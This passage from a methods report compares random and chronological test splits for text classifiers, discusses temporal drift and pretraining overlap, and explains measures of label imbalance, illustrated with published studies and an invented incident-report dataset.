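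Validation data belong between the training and test periods. A validation set drawn at random from the training period favours settings that suit that period, such as training long enough to memorise the names of current projects. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) order social media posts by date and use the earliest 70 percent for training, the next 10 percent for validation and the latest 20 percent for testing. Setting aside the validation period makes the training data older than they need to be, so once the company has fixed its settings, it can train again on the training and validation data together before running the test.

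When labelling is slow, the split should leave a gap between the training and test periods. If reviewers take up to three months, a classifier launched on 1 January can rely on complete labels only for reports received by the end of September. Training the test classifier on everything received up to 31 December would give it labels that the real one lacked at launch. The company could instead include any reports already labelled by 1 January, but the recent ones would be those that reviewers finished quickly, which may well be the easy cases.

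An incident in December can produce follow-up reports in January that repeat much of the original wording. To learn how the classifier handles new incidents, the company should drop these follow-ups from the test set, along with near-copies of training reports. But follow-ups also arrive in real use, so a second score that includes them is worth computing.

A single cut tests the classifier on only one later period. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) uses reader comments posted on a German newspaper's website between November 2018 and June 2020. A test on the last few months of comments covers the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, unlike a test on the summer of 2019. With five years of reports, the company could cut after the second, third and fourth years and test on the year after each cut. The three results would be related, since each training set contains the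 previous one, but they would show whether one unusual year is responsible for a drop in performance.

### Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues assembled five datasets of dated examples, covering six tasks. Two of the tasks use ordinary text. In one, the classifier predicts which of 11 news categories a HuffPost article belongs to from its headline. In the other, it predicts which of 172 primary categories an arXiv paper belongs to from its title. The remaining tasks use yearbook photographs, satellite images and hospital codes.

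Their main test uses one fixed cut. If R_t is the accuracy on test period t and there are n test periods, the two scores are

Average = (1/n) × Σ R_t

Worst = the smallest R_t

A classifier with accuracies of 80, 76 and 69 percent in three successive years has an average accuracy of 75 percent and a worst-period accuracy of 69 percent. The average weights every period equally, however many texts it contains, so in the HuffPost data the 3,890 headlines from 2018 count as much as the 11,721 from 2016.

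The second test imitates a system that its developers keep updating. At each period t they update the model and test it on the next K periods. Write R_{t,j} for the accuracy in period j of the model from period t, and T for the number of starting periods:

Stream average = 1/(T × K) × Σ_t Σ_j R_{t,j}, with j running from t+1 to t+K

Stream worst = (1/T) × Σ_t (the smallest R_{t,j} among those K periods)

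K is three years for HuffPost and six for arXiv. Near the end of the data, fewer than K later periods remain, so anyone who copies this design has to stop early or average over fewer periods. The stream version of the worst score averages minima, so one very bad year can be hard to see in it.

The table gives the fixed-cut results for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, after ordinary training.

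| Task | Training years | Test years | Accuracy, held-out texts from training years | Average accuracy, test years | Worst test year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 44.1% |

Most of the accuracy drop on HuffPost appears in the first test year. Accuracy averages 70.4 percent over the three test years and is 68.7 percent in the worst, so it can be no higher than 73.8 percent in the best. Every test year therefore shows at least 5.6 points of the 9-point drop, and a publisher that retrained once a year would still lose those points.

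Across the six tasks, the fixed-cut results for ordinary training show a mean drop of 11.5 percentage points, or 14.6 percent of the starting score. The paper's abstract instead gives an average drop of 20 percent, a number other researchers have repeated. Holzinger and Colletti cite roughly 20 percent for the arXiv task, where the drop is 7.8 points, or 15 percent of the starting accuracy.

Even the smaller figures are higher than an arbitrary cut would typically give, because Yao and colleagues tried every cut that left between 40 and 80 percent of the data for training and kept the one with the largest gap between earlier and later accuracy. As with WILDS, this selection exaggerates the drop to expect from an average classifier. The HuffPost task also has a bias that understates the drop. It uses only the 11 categories that appear in every year, which excludes any that the site introduced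 or abandoned during the period, and new labels are among the hardest changes for a classifier to handle.

None of the 12 tested alternatives to ordinary training was consistently better. They included methods for finding patterns common to all time periods and methods for updating a model step by step without losing what it learned earlier.

### Checking whether later texts are harder

If performance drops after the cut, the classifier may be out of date, or the later texts may be harder for any classifier, for example because headlines have become shorter. Yao and colleagues separate the two explanations with what they call a mixed split. They train a second model on data from all the years, including the later ones, and test it on the same period. If the later texts are harder, this model should also do badly.

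On HuffPost, the mixed model, whose training data covered the test years, reached 78.1 percent and recovered 7.7 of the 9.0 points originally lost. On arXiv, the mixed model reached 52.1 percent and recovered 6.2 of the 7.8 points. Most of the drop on both tasks thus seems to come from missing recent training data. Label frequencies also changed over the years in every dataset, so some of the drop may be label shift, which a mixed split cannot separate from a change in wording.

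One weakness of this control is that the paper does not explain whether the mixed training set excluded texts from later years, all of which belong to the test set in the ordinary setup. If it did not, the mixed model was trained on some of the texts used to test it. This seems not to have happened with HuffPost, since the mixed model scored below 79.4 percent, and a model trained on most of the test headlines would probably have scored above that.

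The other weakness is that one task contradicts the general conclusion. Yao and colleagues write that the gap between the standard and mixed splits is large on all their tasks. But in predicting whether a patient will be back in hospital within 15 days, the mixed model scored lower than the standard one, 57.2 percent against 61.3. Results on this task varied by several points between training runs, so the reversal may be noise. Either way, the control doesn't support the idea that the model for this task was out of date.

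To repeat this test, a company should reserve some reports from the later period for testing and train both models on the same number of reports, as in the control for a held-out site.

### Drift matrices

Holzinger and Colletti extend the idea to every possible cut. They divide the data into K periods and train K models, the first on period 1, the second on periods 1 and 2, and so on. Then they test every model on every period and record the scores in a K × K drift matrix. Entry M_ij is the score on period j of the model trained on periods 1 through i. To keep training texts out of the tests, they hold out 30 percent of each period and test a model only on that part of the periods it was trained on. For later periods, they test on all the texts.

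Here is an invented matrix for the incident reports, with accuracy in percent.

| Trained through | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 84 | 79 | 72 |
| 2024 | 83 | 85 | 78 |
| 2025 | 83 | 84 | 86 |

The diagonal holds each model's score on the last period it trained on, and the average of these scores, 85, is the in-distribution score. The three entries above the diagonal are scores on later periods. They average 76.3, so the decay, defined as the difference between the two averages, is 8.7 points.

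The 2023 model in the top row loses 12 points in two years. This is not because the 2025 reports are hard in themselves, since the model with current data gets 86 percent on them. The last column keeps the test year fixed and shows an improvement from 72 to 86 percent. It doesn't show how much of that improvement is due to newer reports and how much to more of them, because the model in the bottom row has three years of data and the one in the top row has one.

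Holzinger and Colletti also plot scores against the time between the training cutoff and the test:

F(ℓ) = the average of M_{i,i+ℓ} over all cutoffs i

In the example, F(1) is the average of 79 and 78, or 78.5, and F(2) is 72. They intend this curve to separate the effect of time from the difficulty of particular years. It does this reasonably well at short distances, but at the longest distance only one entry is left, from the model with the least training data, tested on the last year.

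The overall decay is similarly weighted towards old models. The arXiv data run from 2000 to 2025, which gives 26 yearly periods and 325 entries that test a model on a year after its training data end. The 13 earliest cutoffs account for 247 of these entries, so the average mostly describes models whose training data end in 2012 or earlier. The entries next to the diagonal, which test each model on the year right after its cutoff, are more useful to a reader who plans to retrain every year.

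For the arXiv task, the classifier reads a title and abstract and decides which of seven categories in physics and computer science apply. The score is macro AUC, the unweighted average of the categories' AUCs. Four families of small networks, from simple feed-forward ones to Transformers, used the output of RoBERTa, whose weights stayed fixed. All four scored about 97 to 98 in distribution and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later years. The size of the drop depended heavily on the cutoff date.

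| Training data end in | Test years | Drop, feed-forward | Drop, recurrent | Drop, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2001–2025 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 2008 | 2009–2025 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 2016 | 2017–2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These figures are much milder than the arXiv result in Wild-Time, but the tasks are very different. Wild-Time's task of choosing among 172 categories from a title alone is harder than recognising seven broad ones from a title and an abstract. AUC is also unaffected by how common each category is, so it would stay the same if machine learning papers became ten times as common while the papers in each category read as before. A user who had fixed a cut-off on the confidence scores years earlier might still notice a change.

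### Evidence against random splits

In 2019, Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick argued that researchers should stop relying on the one standard split that comes with a dataset, because systems change places when the split changes. They recommended using many random splits. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too optimistic as well. They took seven language tasks and compared scores on random splits with scores on new texts that users would expect the system to handle. To compare tasks, they report the share of a guessing baseline's error that the model removes:

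r = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the model's score and b the baseline's. If guessing is right 20 percent of the time and the model 75 percent, r is 0.55/0.80, or 0.69.

| Task | Random split | New texts | Where the new texts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| News genre from a headline | 0.681 | 0.618 | Last year of the same collection |
| Emoji prediction for tweets | 0.125 | 0.091 | Last day of the same collection |
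| Parts of speech in news | 0.962 | 0.927 | Another news agency |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.450 | Another collection of books |

The largest gap in the table, by far, is for a task whose new texts come from another source. Søgaard and colleagues treat the old and new texts as one domain because both are books, but in this report's terms the source changed along with any change in date. Where only the date changed, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.03. The study is therefore stronger evidence that random splits overestimate performance than that time is the reason.

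They also built a deliberately hard test set from a random text and its nearest neighbours, so that it would differ as much as possible from the training set. On average, these scores came closest to those on new texts, but they were still too high on four of the seven tasks. The choice of split also changed a ranking. A part-of-speech tagger with an extra layer for label sequences scored higher than a version without it on random splits (0.962 to 0.952) but lower on the new texts (0.927 to 0.930). They prefer to collect several independent test sets, with deliberately difficult splits as the second-best option.

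#### Rumours that share a topic

The largest drops are in rumour detection. Mu and colleagues re-evaluated classifiers that decide whether a post is a rumour, using four collections of posts, three from Twitter and one from the Chinese platform Weibo. The table compares BERT, a pretrained language model, with logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler method. Scores are macro-F1, and guessing would give about 50.

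| Collection | Test posts | BERT, random | BERT, chronological | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 149 | 87.9 | 52.8 | 85.0 | 41.4 |
| Twitter 16 | 80 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 89.3 | 48.7 |
| PHEME | 1,160 | 84.8 | 75.7 | 80.9 | 63.5 |
| Weibo | 933 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 77.9 |

On the two small collections, classifiers that looked excellent with a random split do about as well as guessing when the data is split by time. Mu and colleagues attribute the drop to near-copies and shared topics. A rumour spreads within a few days in many posts with almost the same wording, and a random split puts some of those posts in the training set and others in the test set. One example is a complaint that nobody mourned the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker. The random split put six versions of it in the training set and four in the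 test set, and BERT classified all four correctly.

However, near-copies explain little of the gap between random and chronological splits. With a random split of Twitter 15, 35 of the 149 test posts were within 20 character edits of a training post. BERT labelled all 35 correctly, but it also labelled 102 of the other 114 correctly, or 89 percent. With a chronological split, it labelled only 57 percent correctly. Removing near-copies and then splitting at random therefore leaves most of the inflation in the score. The rest of the gap presumably comes from posts that discuss the same event in different words.

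PHEME allows a more direct check because its posts concern nine news events. When Mu and colleagues trained BERT on eight events and tested it on the ninth, regardless of dates, it scored 70.7, slightly below its scores on chronological splits and far below its 84.8 on the random split. In this collection, the change of event seems to cause the drop. A chronological split is a practical way to put new events in the test set when posts aren't labelled by event.

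Twitter 16 and Weibo have a deeper defect, because their rumours and non-rumours come from periods that do not overlap. With a random split, a classifier can infer the label from anything that reveals the date. An ordinary chronological split is impossible, so Mu and colleagues sorted the rumours and non-rumours by date separately, cut each list at the same percentages, and joined the parts. The table uses this version for all four collections. The latest rumours then serve as test posts even if they are older than some of the non-rumours in training. No real detector works under such conditions, and it is hard to know what a score of 47.2 on 80 such posts means. The advice to collect every label from every source also applies to time periods.

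#### A fairer comparison

Besides covering different dates, random and chronological splits usually have different test texts and often different amounts of training data. Justen and colleagues removed both of these differences in their study of comment moderation. Their collection has 256,173 comments, of which the newspaper's moderators rejected 16,850. The test comments come from the last eight months. One training set contains comments from the year before, and the control set is a sample of the same size from the entire period. Neither contains any test comments. Since both classifiers are trained on the same number of comments and tested on the same ones, a difference in their scores has to come from when people wrote the training comments.

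The classifier trained only on older comments did worse, and its performance fell sharply in the first months of the pandemic, when words such as "quarantine" entered the discussion. In a second test, Justen and colleagues split the collection into five four-month blocks of 5,007 comments each, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. This resembles a drift matrix, except that every model has the same amount of training data. They found that performance can fall quickly as the training data age. They cite earlier evidence of fast decay from a study of Italian tweets, in which the F1 scores of two abusive-language detectors fell by 0.23 and 0.28 over six months.

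The control set can contain comments on the same article as a test comment, or from the same argument between two readers. Part of its lead may come from this overlap. Keeping all the comments on an article on one side of the split would show how large that part is.

### Classifiers that keep working

Some classifiers lose little performance over time. Models for the seven arXiv categories lost about 2 points over the nine years after 2016. BERT lost under 4 points on Weibo, and the news classifier of Søgaard and colleagues had a gap of 0.06 in a year. Physics papers contain hundreds of stable technical terms that indicate their topic, whereas a rumour detector trained on a few hundred posts has little to learn from except the people and places in the news that month. Classifiers that can rely on stable vocabulary probably degrade more slowly than those that rely on names in the news, though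 nobody has tested this across a representative set of tasks.

Wild-Time cannot show how often performance stays stable over time, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop. They excluded a rainfall dataset based on weather measurements because a model trained on all months scored 47.6 percent, barely more than the 46.1 percent of a model trained only on earlier months.

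A random split is also the right choice for some uses. A library labelling a backlog of old books can draw a random sample from the backlog, have cataloguers label it, and train and test on that sample. This works because the classifier will never be used on texts from after the training period. It is misleading, however, to present a score from a random split as a forecast of performance on later texts.

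### The cost of older training data

A chronological test can be too pessimistic because it trains the classifier on older data than the deployed classifier will have. Suppose the company has reports up to December 2026 and tests on those from 2026. The tested classifier's training data ends in December 2025, or in June 2025 if the next six months are used for validation. The classifier deployed in January 2027 will have been trained on reports from 2026 as well. If the training data ends in June 2025, the test measures performance 6 to 18 months after the last training report, so it will probably underestimate performance in the first months of use.

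Søgaard and colleagues measured how much the age of training data can matter for generating news headlines, a different task from classification. They trained three identical models on about 1.7 million articles each and tested them on articles from 2004. They scored the models with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a generated headline shares with the original.

| Training articles | ROUGE-2 on 2004 |
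|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 0.161 |
| 1999–2003 | 0.208 |
| Random half of 1994–2003 | 0.205 |
| No model, first sentence copied | 0.110 |

Training on data five years older removed about half of the model's advantage over copying. One cause was a small spelling change, from "U.S." to "US". Training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the recent half, so older articles did little harm as long as recent ones were included.

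Wild-Time's result on arXiv paper titles suggests that emphasizing recent texts can help. Ordinary training, which mixes all the years, scored 45.9 percent on later titles. Training on each year in turn, from oldest to most recent, raised this to 50.3 percent but lowered the score on held-out titles from the training years by 2.4 points. The same procedure brought no gain on HuffPost.

These findings are reasons to make the training data in a chronological test as recent as they will be when the classifier is in use. The company can retrain with the validation period included after choosing its settings, as described above, and report scores for each month after the cut instead of a single yearly average. If it plans to update the classifier every quarter, it can test several cuts and use the scores from the first three months after each. After the test, it should train the final version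 on all its data, though it will have no test score for that version.

### Texts that a pretrained model has already read

Most text classifiers now start from a language model pretrained on large amounts of internet text, and splitting the labelled data by date does not limit the dates of that text. A designer may train a classifier on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and test it on headlines from 2018, even though its language model was pretrained on articles from 2018. The language model will have learned names and phrases that no model could have learned in 2015, so the measured drop in performance will usually be too small.

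In the milder form of this overlap, the model has read texts from the test period, or even the test texts themselves, but not their labels. In the more serious form, it has read the labels too. The web page of an arXiv paper shows its category next to the title, and a fact-checking site prints its verdict under the rumour, so a large model may remember the label.

The first place to check for overlap is the developer's documentation, which often gives the date at which the training text ends. If it doesn't, the release date is a safe upper limit, provided the developer has not updated the model since and the model cannot search the web. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can also measure how well it predicts news texts from successive months. Its predictions usually get worse after the cutoff, though the change can be gradual because the training text tends to include less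 from the last months before the cutoff.

Several of the results above are open to this objection. DistilBERT appeared in 2019, after the whole HuffPost test period and part of the arXiv one. Mu and colleagues note that BERT is more recent than all four rumour collections, and suggest this is one reason it beats logistic regression on chronological splits. BERT clearly beats it on PHEME and Weibo, but not on Twitter 16. On an ordinary chronological split of Twitter 15, BERT scored 52.9 against 56.4 for logistic regression, so its pretraining data gave it no advantage there.

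Overlap between pretraining and test data tends to hide a drop in performance, so it does not weaken the case against random splits. The word-count classifiers of Mu and colleagues and of Justen and colleagues were not pretrained, and neither were the headline models of Søgaard and colleagues. All of them did worse when their training data were older than the test data.

The results that show little decline over time are the ones in doubt. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small drop on arXiv to pretraining, which had already covered the vocabulary. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so nobody in 2000 could have built a classifier that combined labels up to 2000 with pretraining on text from the following two decades. Its loss of 3 or 4 points over 25 years therefore doesn't indicate how a classifier built today will age.

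Some of their data doesn't fit this explanation. The models with labels up to 2024 lost only 0.2 points on papers from 2025, which cannot have been in RoBERTa's pretraining data. ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, which both came out after BERT, had the largest drops on the arXiv task, at 7.3 and 6.5 points, while BERT lost 3.1. Pretraining on later text is evidently not enough to keep a classifier stable.

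The public collections discussed here no longer include a period that postdates the training data of current language models, since the latest test texts in Wild-Time are from 2022. One solution is to collect texts written after the model's cutoff, which gives a clean test but covers only a short period. Another is to use a language model whose training text ends before the split date. Such a model has usually been trained on less text, so a low score may reflect a weaker model rather than the passage of time. The best comparison is with a second model of the same size and design, trained on an equal amount of text up to a later date.

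Unlike most researchers' data, the company's incident reports have never been on the internet, so a language model cannot have memorised them or their labels. Its training data may still include information about a chemical that came into use in 2025, which would give the model an unfair advantage in a test meant to simulate conditions at the end of 2024.

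## Measuring how unequal the labels are

Splitting a dataset by domain or date also splits the examples of each label, which leaves few examples of a rare label in each part. In the running example, label A has 6,000 training reports and label E has 100. Several measures express this inequality as a number. Each omits some information, and two measures can give opposite rankings of which of two datasets is more unequal.

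### Inequality in one number

The imbalance ratio is the count of the most frequent label divided by the count of the least frequent one, here 6,000/100, or 60. The other labels don't affect it. If B, C and D each had 6,000 reports, or each had 100, the ratio would still be 60. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists this among the ratio's pitfalls.

*How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) uses "imbalance ratio" for a different formula, which divides each label's count by the count of all other examples, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of labels. This formula gives 1.6 on the incident reports, so a published imbalance ratio is hard to interpret without its formula.

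Shannon entropy takes every label into account. If p_k is the share of label k, then

H = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

For the incident reports, H is 1.06. Its maximum is ln K, or 1.61 here, when all labels are equally frequent. Dividing H by this maximum gives a normalised entropy of about 0.66, on a scale from 0 (every report has the same label) to 1. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) recommends this division because raw entropy depends on the number of labels, so comparing it between tasks is misleading. *MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark of tabular datasets, counts a dataset as balanced above 0.7 and imbalanced below 0.3. By that convention, the incident reports fall just short of balanced, although A has 60 times as many reports as E.

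The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of labels. Here it is e^1.06, or about 2.9, so the five labels are about as varied as three equally frequent ones.

The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. *CityGuessr* (2024), a paper on working out where videos were filmed, gives a form that is easy to compute by hand. Rank the labels from least to most frequent, and let n_i be the count of the label with rank i:

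G = 2 × Σ (i × n_i) / (K × Σ n_i) − (K + 1)/K

Here the value is 2 × 43,900/50,000 − 6/5, or about 0.56. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.8 for five labels. *Dataset balancing can hurt model performance* (2023) gives the formula without a 1/K term. The omission makes little difference for that paper's 527 sound categories, but here it would lower the result from 0.56 to 0.36.

The table compares the training data with the same data plus a sixth label, F, which has only 2 reports, and with the label shares a year later.

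| Measure | Training data | With label F added | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance ratio | 60 | 3,000 | 9 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Effective number of labels | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Label F accounts for 0.02 percent of the reports, but adding it multiplies the imbalance ratio by 50. The effective number barely changes. Normalised entropy and Gini change somewhat because both compare the data with an even spread over K labels, and adding F raises K from five to six. Papers that report either measure should therefore state whether K includes labels without examples. The library catalogue of D'Souza and colleagues uses 41,218 subjects from a vocabulary of 207,001, and counting the unused subjects would lower its normalised entropy by 13 percent.

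Another measure, the imbalance degree, is meant to reflect both the size of the inequality and the number of rare labels. If m of the K labels have a share below 1/K, the degree is m − 1 plus a fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction is the distance of the label shares from an even distribution, divided by the largest distance possible with m such labels. Two examples in *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) show a weakness of this measure. With counts of 1, 1,000 and 1,000, one label has a share below a third, so the degree is at most 1. With counts of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,003, two labels have a share below a third, so the degree is above 1, and this almost perfectly even dataset is rated as more imbalanced than the first.

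None of these numbers shows how much data a rare label has. If the company had ten times as many reports for every label, it would have 1,000 examples of E, but the first column of the table would stay the same. A benchmark should include the label counts as well.

### When a text has several labels

If texts can carry several labels, the shares of texts with each label can add up to more than one. *Dataset balancing can hurt model performance* therefore computes Gini from each label's share of all label assignments. *Dealing with Difficult Minority Labels in Imbalanced Mutilabel Data Sets* (Charte, Rivera and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate ratio for each label, IRLbl, which is the count of the most frequent label divided by that label's count. For labels A to E, the ratios are 1, 2.4, 6, 15 and 60, and their mean, MeanIR, is 16.9. The coefficient of variation of these ratios, CVIR, is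 their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is 1.46 here and would be 0 if all labels were equally frequent.

MeanIR compares labels with each other, so it can be low even when every label is rare. Suppose each of 1,000 labels applies to 3 texts in 1,000. Every ratio is 1, and so is MeanIR, but for each label there are about 332 texts without it for every text with it. *Multi-Label Sampling based on Local Label Imbalance* (Liu, Blekas and Tsoumakas, 2020) describes a second ratio, ImR, that measures this imbalance by dividing the larger of those two groups by the smaller.

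Rare labels may occur alone or alongside frequent ones. Charte and colleagues designed SCUMBLE (Score of Concurrence among Imbalanced Labels) to tell these cases apart. For one text, it uses the ratios of the labels that the text carries:

SCUMBLE = 1 − (geometric mean of the ratios) / (arithmetic mean of the ratios)

A text with a single label, or with equally frequent labels, scores 0 because the two means are equal. A report with labels A and E has ratios of 1 and 60, whose means are 7.7 and 30.5, so it scores 0.75. A report with D and E scores 0.20. The score for a dataset is the average over its texts. The formula that Charte and colleagues print also includes a factor of zero for every label the text lacks, which would make nearly every score 1, but Liu and colleagues give a usable version.

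A dataset's average SCUMBLE can be low even when a rare label always appears with a common one. Suppose the company starts to allow several labels per report, the label counts stay the same, and all 100 E reports also carry A, while every other report has one label. The average is then only 0.008 because so few reports carry E. Averaging over only the E reports gives 0.75. Charte and colleagues call this per-label average SCUMBLELbl.

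This matters for oversampling, a common remedy that adds copies of texts with rare labels to the training set, because copying a text copies all its labels. If the company adds nine copies of each E report, E goes from 100 to 1,000 reports, but A also goes from 6,000 to 6,900. A stays 5,900 reports ahead of E however many copies the company adds, and B, C and D become rarer relative to A. Deleting texts with frequent labels also removes rare labels, since some of those texts carry both.

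Charte and colleagues tested this on six datasets by copying texts with rare combinations of labels. In a set of emails with 3.4 labels per text and a SCUMBLE of 0.30, copying reduced MeanIR by 27 percent, from 72.6 to 53.3. In a set of medical texts with 1.2 labels per text and a SCUMBLE of 0.05, it reduced MeanIR by 85 percent, from 68.4 to 10.6. Across the three datasets with a SCUMBLE above 0.3, the average reduction works out at 7 percent, against 78 percent for the other three. (Charte and colleagues give 6 and 52 percent. The second figure is hard to square with their results for deletion, which increased the imbalance on two of those three datasets.)

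Six datasets are not many, and a low SCUMBLE may just mean that most texts have one label. A more even training set also didn't always improve classification. On the medical texts, F1 fell from 0.924 to 0.916 after oversampling. Charte and colleagues propose splitting a problematic text into two copies, one with its rare labels and one with its frequent labels. Liu and colleagues object that this adds noise, because identical texts then have different labels.

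Label counts also don't measure how similar the texts with a rare label are to each other. A hundred E reports may be plenty if they all describe the same sort of accident, but far too few if each reads like a typical A report. Liu and colleagues measure this by finding the texts most similar to each rare-label text and computing the share that lack the label. A share near 0 means the rare-label texts form a cluster, and a share near 1 means they are scattered among others. The result depends on the similarity measure, so it is less reproducible than a count.

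### Where the head ends

A benchmark that reports separate scores for frequent and rare labels needs a cutoff between them. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) argues that "long-tailed" refers to a set of qualitative properties, not a distribution that can be modeled precisely. If so, every cutoff is a convention, because the data contain no natural boundary.

One convention is to group labels by frequency rank. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024) compares the least frequent, middle and most frequent 10 percent of hospital codes in two versions of MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The least frequent group has 397 to 449 training documents per code in the version with only 50 codes, while the most frequent group starts at 308 in the version with the longer code list. A code in the most frequent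 group of the longer list can therefore have fewer training documents than any code in the least frequent group of the 50-code version.

A second convention defines the head by its share of examples. In *Towards Heterogeneous Long-tailed Learning*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2023) add labels to the head, starting with the most frequent, until they cover 80 percent of the examples. The Pareto-LT ratio is the number of remaining labels divided by the number in the head. It is 4.0 for EURLEX-4K, a set of European laws, and 20 for AmazonCat-13K, a set of product descriptions. The head therefore contains about 800 of EURLEX-4K's 3,956 labels but only about 635 of AmazonCat-13K's 13,330. Wang and colleagues intend the ratio to reflect the number of labels as well as the skew, but it doesn't reliably reflect the number. If all labels are equally frequent, the ratio is 0.25 whether there are ten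 labels or ten thousand. Other shares are possible. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2023) notes that 6 of 113 types of software vulnerability account for half the samples in its dataset.

The third convention groups labels by number of training examples, as *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does with its Many, Medium and Few groups. It is the most useful of the three for judging a classifier, since it depends directly on how much the classifier had to learn from. Charte and colleagues use a different rule and count a label as rare if its ratio is above MeanIR.

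The four rules divide the five labels of the running example in four different ways.

| Rule | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent fifth of the labels | A | B, C, D, E |
| Most frequent labels, up to 80% of reports | A, B | C, D, E |
| More than 500 training reports | A, B, C | D, E |
| Ratio no higher than MeanIR | A, B, C, D | E |

The last rule puts D in the head because E's ratio of 60 raises the mean to 16.9, above D's ratio of 15.

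A label's group can also change with the split. A label might have 60 training examples under a random split and 40 under a chronological one, so a cutoff of 50 would put it in the head under the random split and in the tail under the chronological one. To compare tail scores between the two splits, a designer should define the groups from one set of counts and use them for both.

### How far the labels have moved

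The measures so far describe one set of texts. To compare the label shares of two sets, p and q, the simplest choice is total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |p_k − q_k|

In the running example, A falls by 15 percentage points over the year, while C, D and E rise by 5, 6 and 4. The sizes of these changes add up to 30 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.15. This means 15 percent of the training reports would need a different label to produce the later shares. The measure gives little weight to rare labels. For example, E becomes five times as common but adds less to the total than D, which becomes 2.5 times as common.

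Wasserstein distance multiplies the share that has to move by the distance it moves, so it needs a distance between every two labels. If all labels are 1 apart, it equals total variation, 0.15. If A to E are grades of severity, one step apart, it is 0.44. If the order were A, E, D, C, B, the same data would give 0.31. Subject headings have no obvious order, so a designer would have to derive distances from a hierarchy or from the meaning of the labels. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) reports the Wasserstein distance between training and test labels under a chronological split as a multiple of the distance under a random split. A random baseline is a good idea, but such multiples are hard to compare between datasets because the random distance shrinks as a dataset grows, which raises the multiple even if the labels change by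 the same amount.

Sampling error increases the measured distance most when there are many labels. With five labels and 1,000 test reports, sampling error alone would produce a total variation distance of about 0.02, far below 0.15. With 10,000 equally frequent labels and 10,000 label assignments in the test set, it would produce about 0.37. Evaluators can account for this by computing the distance for several random splits of the same sizes and reporting it next to the distance for the actual split.

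A single comparison may also hide changes within a period. Du, Minku and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Label Transfer Learning in Non-Stationary Data Streams* that a group that starts as the majority in a stream of texts can later become the minority. Computing imbalance separately for each month or year would reveal this.

### Labels that go missing

Before training, a designer should check which labels occur in each of the training and test sets. An ordinary classifier cannot learn a label with no training examples, and how well it recognises a label cannot be measured without test examples of that label.

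The library dataset that D'Souza and colleagues released in March 2026 has three sets of 90,452, 19,949 and 26,168 records, with about three subjects per record. The split balances record types and languages but not subjects, and only 6,164 of the 41,218 subjects occur in all three sets.

Low coverage does not prove that the sets differ in content, because most subjects in a long-tailed vocabulary are too rare for full coverage. If the records were assigned at random in the same proportions, a subject with three records would have an 11 percent chance of appearing in all three sets, and one with ten records would have a 69 percent chance.

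D'Souza and colleagues also report a Jaccard index of 0.36 for the training and test sets, which is the number of subjects the sets share divided by the number that occur in either. The index would be 0.36 if the training set had 1,000 subjects and the test set had 360, all of which also occur in training. The classifier could then have learned every test subject. The index would also be 0.36 if each set had 1,000 subjects and they shared 530, but then 47 percent of the test subjects would be new. The share of test labels that never occur in training is more informative, as is the share of test label assignments that involve them.

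D'Souza and colleagues' weighted version of the index accounts for how often each subject occurs, and is 0.21 for the training and validation sets. They interpret the low values as a sign that shared subjects occur at different rates. But the pattern of values suggests that they used raw counts. If so, two sets of such unequal size could hardly score above 0.22, even if each subject made up the same share of both.

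The reported values of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each label's shares in the two sets, are also large. This divergence is infinite when a label occurs in the first set but not the second, so the finite values reported must depend on how the calculation treated missing labels. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each set with the average of the two. It ranges from 0.16 to 0.26, but without a random baseline, it is unclear how much of that is due to chance. The chi-squared statistics of 37,000 to 49,000 are weaker evidence of a difference than their size suggests, because chance alone would produce a value roughly equal to the number of labels compared.

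### Stratified splits

Stratified splitting keeps each label's share about the same in the training and test sets. When each text has only one label, this is easy to do by splitting each label's texts separately in the same proportions. This makes rare labels less likely to be left out of either set by chance. Under a random split with 20 percent of texts for testing, a label with five texts has a 33 percent chance of being absent from the test set.

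When texts can have several labels, a designer could treat each combination of labels as a separate category. *Multi-label Ranking* (2021) warns that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels, so many combinations may have only one example. The email collection in the oversampling experiment has 753 combinations among 1,702 messages.

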